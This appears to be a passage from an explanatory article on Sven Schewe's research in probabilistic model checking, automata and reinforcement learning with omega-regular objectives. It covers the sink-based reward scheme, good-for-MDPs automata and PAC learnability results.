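Schewe's work on probabilistic systems grew with an EPSRC project on MDPs and Markov games, which are MDPs with two opposing players. The project ran from October 2010 to November 2013 and employed Fearnley as a researcher. Leslie Ann Goldberg was a co-investigator until June 2013, when Wojtczak took over. The project also partly funded the 2010 minimisation paper, since verifying MDPs requires deterministic automata and smaller automata reduce the computation.

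At Liverpool, Schewe has studied systems in which the time between steps is random. Fearnley, Markus Rabe, Schewe and Lijun Zhang (2011) looked at how to maximise the probability of reaching a goal before a deadline. The usual method divides the time into intervals of length ε and makes an error of order ε² in each. They reduced this error to as little as order ε⁵. Ignoring constant factors, keeping the total error to one in a million over one unit of time takes a million intervals with the usual method and about 32 with theirs.

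### Model checking without determinisation

To compute the best probability of satisfying an objective, a tool usually runs the MDP alongside an automaton for the objective, a combination called their product. If the automaton is nondeterministic, the agent has to choose among its possible transitions before the next random outcome is known.

Suppose an automaton guesses at every step whether the next step will contain a request, and rejects if it is ever wrong. It accepts every run, because each run has a correct sequence of guesses. But if requests come with probability 1/2 at each step, the agent guesses the next n steps correctly with probability 1/2^n, which tends to 0. The product therefore gives a success probability of 0, although the true probability is 1. Some guesses are harmless. For F G ¬r, the agent can wait to guess until the system reaches a part where requests are impossible.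 In general, though, the standard approach determinises the automaton first.

*Lazy probabilistic model checking without determinisation* (2015) shows how to avoid this. Schewe wrote it with Ernst Moritz Hahn, Guangyuan Li, Andrea Turrini and Zhang, who were then at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They first consider Markov chains, which are MDPs without choices. With probability 1, a finite chain ends up in a part that it never leaves and whose states it visits infinitely often. In the product with the subset construction, each such part satisfies the objective with probability either 0 or 1. The algorithm therefore only has to find the parts where this probability is 1 and compute the probability of reaching them.

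For example, suppose that a process shuts down for good with probability 0.3, and otherwise stays active and sends a request with probability 1/2 at every step. The probability of F G ¬r is therefore 0.3. The algorithm has up to three tests for each of the two parts:

1. The subset test rejects a part if no guess ever takes an accepting transition there, and accepts it if some transition is accepting for every guess. Here it decides neither part, since staying in q is accepting and staying in w is not.
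2. The breakpoint test also tracks a second set, the states reached by guesses that have taken an accepting transition since the last reset. If this set catches up with the full set, the test records a success and resets it. In the active part, q enters the second set, but the next request removes it, and w never enters. The second set keeps emptying without ever catching up, so the test rejects this part. After the shutdown, the second set stays at {q} while the full set is {w, q}, so the test is inconclusive.
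3. The multi-breakpoint test repeats the second test from smaller starting sets. If it starts from {q} after the shutdown, the second set catches up at every step, so the test accepts.

The breakpoint test is a coarse version of Schewe's 2009 trees that keeps only the root and the union of its children. Each of the n automaton states is in neither set, in the root's set only, or in both, so there are at most 3^n combinations. For n = 10, this is 59,049, whereas (1.65n)^n is about 1.5 trillion.

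In an MDP, the algorithm looks for parts in which the agent can choose to remain forever. It may have to run the third test from several states in such a part, because the agent might avoid the state from which the test succeeds. Linear programming then finds the best way to reach a good part.

Hahn and colleagues built the method into their tool IscasMC and compared it with PRISM, an established tool for probabilistic systems that determinises the automaton. On random formulas, the two performed similarly when the formulas were short, and IscasMC did relatively better as they grew. For one property of two linked clusters of 16 workstations, IscasMC took 1 second and PRISM took 233. With a slightly longer formula of the same kind, PRISM failed and IscasMC still took 1 second.

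In tests on a self-stabilising protocol, PRISM took 56 to 59 seconds for the shortest formula, and the standard version of IscasMC took 1 to 6. PRISM failed on both longer formulas because it ran out of time or memory while building the deterministic automaton. The subset test alone was enough for all of these cases, so they are better evidence for trying the quick test first than for the full method. For harder cases, determinising only the undecided part was sometimes faster, as with one property that took 4 seconds this way and 79 with the multi-breakpoint test.

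Hahn later joined Schewe in Liverpool on a European fellowship (2017–2019). It funded work on Markov chains whose probabilities contain unknown parameters, so that one computation covers many versions of a system.

### From circuits to neural networks

Schewe's grants, listed in the University of Liverpool's *Professor Sven Schewe*, move towards applications from 2015. The first of these was Energy Efficient Control (2015–2019), an EPSRC project on designing circuits that use less energy. It involved Wojtczak, Richard Mayr in Edinburgh and the company Atrenta, and employed Nicolas Berthier. In related theoretical work, Mayr, Schewe, Totzke and Wojtczak (2017) studied agents that must satisfy a parity objective without ever running out of energy. They showed, contrary to a common belief, that an agent may need unlimited memory even when it can succeed with probability 1.

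The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the British Ministry of Defence, then funded two projects on test metrics for AI (2018–2020 and 2019–2021). For ordinary software, testers can measure how much of the code their tests have run. This measure is of little use for a neural network, because almost every input runs the same code. Berthier, Schewe, Xiaowei Huang and others (2021) proposed measuring instead how well the tests cover the features a network has learned. Their method summarises these features in a probabilistic model, which can also flag unusual inputs while the network is in use.

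A third defence grant (2020–2022) paid for work on safety assurance for autonomous underwater vehicles. Schewe, Huang and their co-authors developed a way to estimate how often an image classifier will fail. They combined the likelihood of different inputs in operation with tests of how robust the classifier is around those inputs. They then used the estimate in a structured argument that the whole vehicle is safe, and tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle. Tang was a research associate on the European project Foundations for Continuous Engineering of Trustworthy Autonomy (2020–2023). Huang led the Liverpool part, which dealt with keeping autonomous systems trustworthy as their developers continue to change them.

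His more recent grants cover a wide range of topics. He is a co-investigator on a programme led by the chemist Matthew Rosseinsky (2021–2027) that uses computation to search for useful new materials. He and Wojtczak are working with Narges Khakpour of Newcastle on security summaries that help developers write secure software. A fellowship for Daniel Hausmann (2024–2026) funded work on "lazy" synthesis. The European Commission is funding Quantum Synthesis from April 2025 to March 2027. The university describes that project only by its title, which suggests that Schewe is extending synthesis to quantum computing.

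## How did this work lead to reinforcement learning with omega-regular objectives?

The 2015 method for model checking without determinisation requires known transition probabilities. Three years later, its automata became part of a method for agents that do not know these probabilities. In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) showed how to turn any omega-regular objective into rewards that guide a learning agent towards satisfying it. The paper, which appeared at a conference in 2019, directly reuses the 2015 paper's translation from Büchi automata.

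Hahn, Schewe and Wojtczak were at Liverpool, and their three co-authors, Mateo Perez, Fabio Somenzi and Ashutosh Trivedi, were at the University of Colorado Boulder. The collaboration probably began through Trivedi. According to Schewe's page, Trivedi had already visited Liverpool on a fellowship to study the control of systems that combine software, physical processes and chance. He also supported the Energy Efficient Control project as a visiting researcher.

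### Why not reward every accepting transition?

An obvious approach, rewarding the agent for every accepting transition in the product of the MDP and the automaton, can favor the wrong strategy because the objective requires accepting transitions to keep occurring forever, but not to occur often. Hahn and colleagues compare a strategy that guarantees an accepting transition every ten steps with one that has a 0.5 probability of accepting at every step and a 0.5 probability of never accepting. The first always satisfies the objective but earns an average reward of only 0.1 per step, while the second earns an expected average of 0.5.

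They illustrate the problem with a small grid in which the agent must avoid a blue cell and visit green cells infinitely often. A safe action always succeeds, and a risky one succeeds with probability p. If p > 1/2, taking the risk gives the highest average reward. Such a threshold would arise if the safe route had an accepting transition at every second step and the risky route, when it succeeded, had one at every step, because their average rewards would then be 1/2 and p. Mild discounting, which makes later rewards count for slightly less, does not help.

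The example was a criticism of 2014 work by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues. They translated the objective into a deterministic Rabin automaton, picked one of the automaton's pairs, then rewarded that pair's good transitions and penalised its bad ones.

A second grid shows why picking a Rabin pair in advance can fail. The agent starts in a corner of a two-by-two grid. The action "go" moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p, while "rest" keeps it in place. The agent must settle in either of the two cells next to the start and never enter the cell diagonally opposite. It can always succeed by going once and then resting. But each pair rewards only one of the two cells, so an agent that lands in the other one moves on and risks entering the forbidden cell. With the first pair, its best chance of success is 1/(2 − p), or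 2/3 for p = 1/2.

### A sink that pays the reward

Hahn and colleagues instead use limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which are deterministic once they enter the part with the accepting transitions. The first part tracks the set of possible states, and the second applies the breakpoint test from the 2015 method. Moving from the first part to the second involves a nondeterministic choice of which possible states to keep, which the agent makes as an extra action.

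They then add a sink, a state that the agent can never leave, and choose a number ζ (zeta) between 0 and 1. Each accepting transition leads to the sink with probability 1 − ζ and continues as before with probability ζ. The agent receives a reward only when it reaches the sink, so it tries to maximise its probability of doing so.

If accepting transitions occur infinitely often, the agent reaches the sink with probability 1, because its chance of avoiding the sink is ζ·ζ·ζ… = 0. A run with only k accepting transitions fails the objective but still reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζ^k. For k = 20, this probability is 88% with ζ = 0.9, 18% with ζ = 0.99 and 0.2% with ζ = 0.9999.

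The probability of reaching the sink is therefore never lower than the true probability of success, and exceeds it by at most (1 − ζ)·f, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into a part of the product that it never leaves. The proof needs to consider only the finitely many strategies that depend on the current state of the product, so there is a positive gap δ between the best success probability and the next best. Once (1 − ζ)·f is smaller than δ for every strategy, no inferior strategy can have the highest probability of reaching the sink. With a gap of 0.05 and f at most 20, for example, any ζ above 0.9975 works.

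If some strategy satisfies the objective with probability 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 works, because only such strategies reach the sink with certainty. In the grid with the blue cell, the safe action is therefore best for all values of p and ζ.

### Experiments with the sink

The six built the method into a tool, Mungojerrie. They tested it on 21 models with 3 to 122 states and automata with 1 to 25 states. The models included both grids and two examples from Sadigh and colleagues. In each case, a model checker with full access to the MDP confirmed the success probability that the learning algorithm had found.

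These are small models, and in 19 of them the best success probability is 1, so in theory any ζ would work. The two exceptions have best probabilities of 0.5 and 0.823. The experiments therefore give little evidence about how hard it is to find a suitable ζ when success is uncertain.

A model called "deferred" shows that the choice can matter even when certain success is possible. The agent decides once between two chains of states. Chain a has accepting transitions until its final part, which has none, while chain b has them only in its final part, where they recur forever. The agent learned over 20,000 episodes of 80 steps using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state.

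With ζ close to 0, the agent almost always reached the sink from chain a, and Q-learning rated the two chains as equally good. Mungojerrie chooses at random among equally rated actions, so the resulting strategy succeeded with probability 0.5. As ζ rose, the estimated value of chain a fell until the algorithm could distinguish the chains, and the success probability jumped to 1. The estimate for chain a reached its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999. These results are consistent with the theorem because chain b is strictly better for every ζ, but at low ζ the difference is too small for the learning algorithm to detect reliably.

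### Who was first?

Hahn and colleagues describe their method as the first solution for model-free learning of omega-regular objectives, but credit Sadigh and colleagues with the first attempt. Their claim is based on the two counterexamples to that attempt and on their proof, which covers every omega-regular objective and every finite MDP. Hosein Hasanbeig, Alessandro Abate and Daniel Kroening worked on the same problem in parallel. The 2018 preprint does not discuss this parallel work, so it does not settle which group was first.

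### Automata that suit a learner

A model checker can work backwards from the goal to find the right guess, but a learning agent has to try the options. A limit-deterministic automaton can offer a great many options for this guess. With ten possible states, for example, the agent has 1,023 non-empty subsets to choose from, and it cannot take back a wrong choice.

In *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019) therefore asked which other automata would work. They call an automaton good for MDPs if, in every finite MDP, an agent that makes the automaton's guesses as it goes can achieve the same success probability as if it did not have to guess. Deterministic and good-for-games automata have this property, as do the limit-deterministic automata from the 2015 paper, but the automaton that has to predict the next request does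 not.

To find more automata that are good for MDPs, they use a game in which two players each move through one of two automata that accept the same runs. The first player chooses each input and a transition in an automaton already known to be good for MDPs. The second player answers with a transition in the other automaton, and must produce an accepting run whenever the first player does. If the second player has a winning strategy, the agent can use it to make the guesses, so the other automaton is also good for MDPs.

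This game misses some suitable automata. One is an automaton for "a occurs infinitely often or b occurs infinitely often" that has to commit to one of the letters. An opponent can wait for it to commit to a and then send only b. In a finite MDP, however, the run eventually settles into a part where the strategy determines which letters recur, so the agent can wait until then and choose correctly. A second version of the game covers such cases by making the first player announce when the run has settled and reveal something about what will recur.

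The paper also introduces "slim" automata, which offer at most two options at each step. A slim automaton tracks the same two sets as the breakpoint test, and the agent can either continue as usual or keep only the second set. A series of these choices replaces a single choice among many subsets. In the worst case, building an automaton that is good for MDPs still takes doubly exponential time in the length of an LTL formula, but Hahn and colleagues report that learning benefits from automata that leave less room for wrong guesses and let the agent correct them later.

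The sink also makes learning harder. With ζ = 0.9999, an agent takes 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it receives a reward, and in an episode of 80 steps its chance of reaching the sink is below 1%. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*, replaced this with a scheme that gives rewards more often and has only one discount parameter. An earlier alternative also gave rewards more often, but it used two interdependent discount parameters, which standard learning software does not easily support.

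The same six authors later applied their approach to games with an opponent and to problems with several objectives ranked by priority. In *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023), they combined it with reward machines, automata that determine the agent's rewards from what has happened so far.

### Smaller automata

The agent learns on the product of the MDP and the automaton, so every extra automaton state can multiply the work. At the AAAI conference in 2026, Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues, in *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning*, presented a way to shrink these automata. Schewe, Yong Li and Qiyi Tang are among the authors. Their method has four steps:

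1. Treat each guess as part of the agent's action. The automaton then has nothing left to guess and is deterministic.
2. Read its accepting transitions as rejecting ones. This gives a co-Büchi automaton for the opposite objective, with the same states.
3. Minimise this automaton with Abu Radi and Kupferman's efficient algorithm for good-for-games co-Büchi automata. The result may contain new guesses.
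4. Read the marks as accepting again and make the new guesses at random. The automaton then accepts each run with probability either 1 or 0, so the random choices do not lower the agent's chance of success.

They tested the reduction on slim automata and on automata from Owl, a leading translation tool. The table gives the number of states for four of their formulas:

| Objective | Owl | Owl, reduced | Slim | Slim, reduced |
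|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b eight steps later, infinitely often | 256 | 256 | 257 | 130 |
| Message protocol with a limit of eight steps | 261 | 21 | 1,277 | 146 |
| Six nested "until" conditions | 433 | 249 | 1,425 | 753 |
| Eight layers of reachability and fairness | 137 | 138 | 138 | 59 |

The reduction shrinks the protocol automaton from Owl by 92% but does not shrink the one for the first formula. In the last row, the reduced Owl automaton is larger because the reduction adds an explicit state for failure. The reduction can also be slow, taking 163 seconds for the slim automaton with nested conditions.

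Weinhuber and colleagues also give a direct construction for objectives that require a finite pattern to recur forever. To check that a is followed by b ten steps later infinitely often, a deterministic automaton has to track at which of the last ten steps a occurred, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. Their automaton tracks one occurrence of a at a time and can drop it and start again at any step. It needs only 11 states, and they built it in 0.09 seconds. The reduced Owl automaton has 1,024 states and took about 24 seconds to build. These experiments measure the size of the automata and the time to build them, but not how much faster an agent learns with them.

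### Can an agent know that it has learned enough?

The theorem about the sink identifies the best strategy, but not how long an agent needs to find it. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved that no general "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee is possible for most LTL objectives. Such a guarantee means that after a limited number of samples, with confidence 1 − δ, the agent has a strategy whose success probability is within ε of the best.

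Their argument uses two MDPs in which an agent has to reach a goal. In the first, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p and action 2 leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. In the second, the actions are swapped. Repeating the right action forever reaches the goal with certainty, while repeating the wrong one never does. The agent cannot tell the two MDPs apart until it has left its starting state. The probability that it leaves within N steps is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is about 1% for p = 1/1,000,000 and N = 10,000. For any N a learning algorithm uses, p can be so small that the algorithm probably has no way to tell which action is right.

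Yang and colleagues extended this argument to every LTL formula whose truth is not settled within a fixed number of steps, including G(r → F g) and even simple safety properties such as "never enter the dead end". They describe the objective that Hahn and colleagues optimise as a relaxation that becomes LTL only in an unreachable limit. This description is too strong for any given MDP, because some ζ below 1 is high enough. But the required ζ depends on f and δ, which the agent cannot calculate without the transition probabilities.

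Schewe's three Colorado co-authors, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, responded with an algorithm that does have a guarantee, in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023). They accept the impossibility result but argue that the number of states and actions does not fully capture how hard an MDP is. They add a measure of the MDP's speed, the ε-recurrence time T. With probability at least 1 − ε, a run has, within T steps, entered a part of the MDP that it never leaves and visited every state there twice. In the example with the two actions, T grows as p shrinks.

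Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities, so it is not model-free. It treats every action it has not yet tried often enough as certain to lead to success, which encourages the agent to explore. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in T, 1/ε, 1/δ and the number of states and actions.

The guarantee requires many samples even in a tiny example. Perez and colleagues tested a grid whose product with the automaton had 12 states, with four actions, T = 19, ε = 1/20 and δ = 1/10. Their formula requires about 71 million samples of an action in a state before the algorithm treats its estimate as reliable. The run took about 40 minutes and guaranteed, with 90% confidence, a result within 0.3 of the best probability. Every strategy they observed was optimal, and they suggest that far fewer samples may be enough. A more basic limitation is that the algorithm needs T, or an upper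 bound on it, as an input, and an agent in an unknown environment usually cannot determine either.

Both theorems hold, so the disagreement is about which assumptions are reasonable. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, accept the impossibility result and note that the guarantees for restricted cases rely on quantities the agent cannot observe. They make the same criticism of the threshold for ζ. This criticism is weaker for objectives that some strategy satisfies with certainty, because every ζ is then correct in theory. Even so, the "deferred" model shows that a poor choice of ζ can mislead a learning algorithm.

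Chang and Bansal aim instead for convergence to the best strategy in the limit. Their algorithm, Quasar, is a version of Q-learning without discounting that learns to reach a target. They proved that it converges with probability 1 without needing any probability or threshold as input, provided that the agent cannot stay forever among states where the outcome is still undecided. Other MDPs can be made to meet this condition by merging the undecided states among which the agent could stay forever, but this requires knowing which transitions are possible. For LTL in general, the earlier algorithms that are guaranteed to converge estimate the transition probabilities.

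### Two funded projects

Schewe has led one project on reinforcement learning and hosted another. UK Research and Innovation funded Yong Li's fellowship, Reinforcement Learning for Finite Horizons (ReLeaF), which ended in October 2024. Objectives with a fixed finite horizon are also the ones for which Yang and colleagues proved PAC guarantees possible. Li and Schewe have since worked with Giuseppe De Giacomo, Christoph Weinhuber and others on MDPs with objectives in logics of finite runs, extended to infinite runs.

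Trivedi returned to Liverpool for the second project, Correct-by-Construction Reinforcement Learning for Implantable Medical Devices. The Royal Society funded it from October 2024 to September 2026 through a Wolfson Visiting Fellowship, with Schewe as host.
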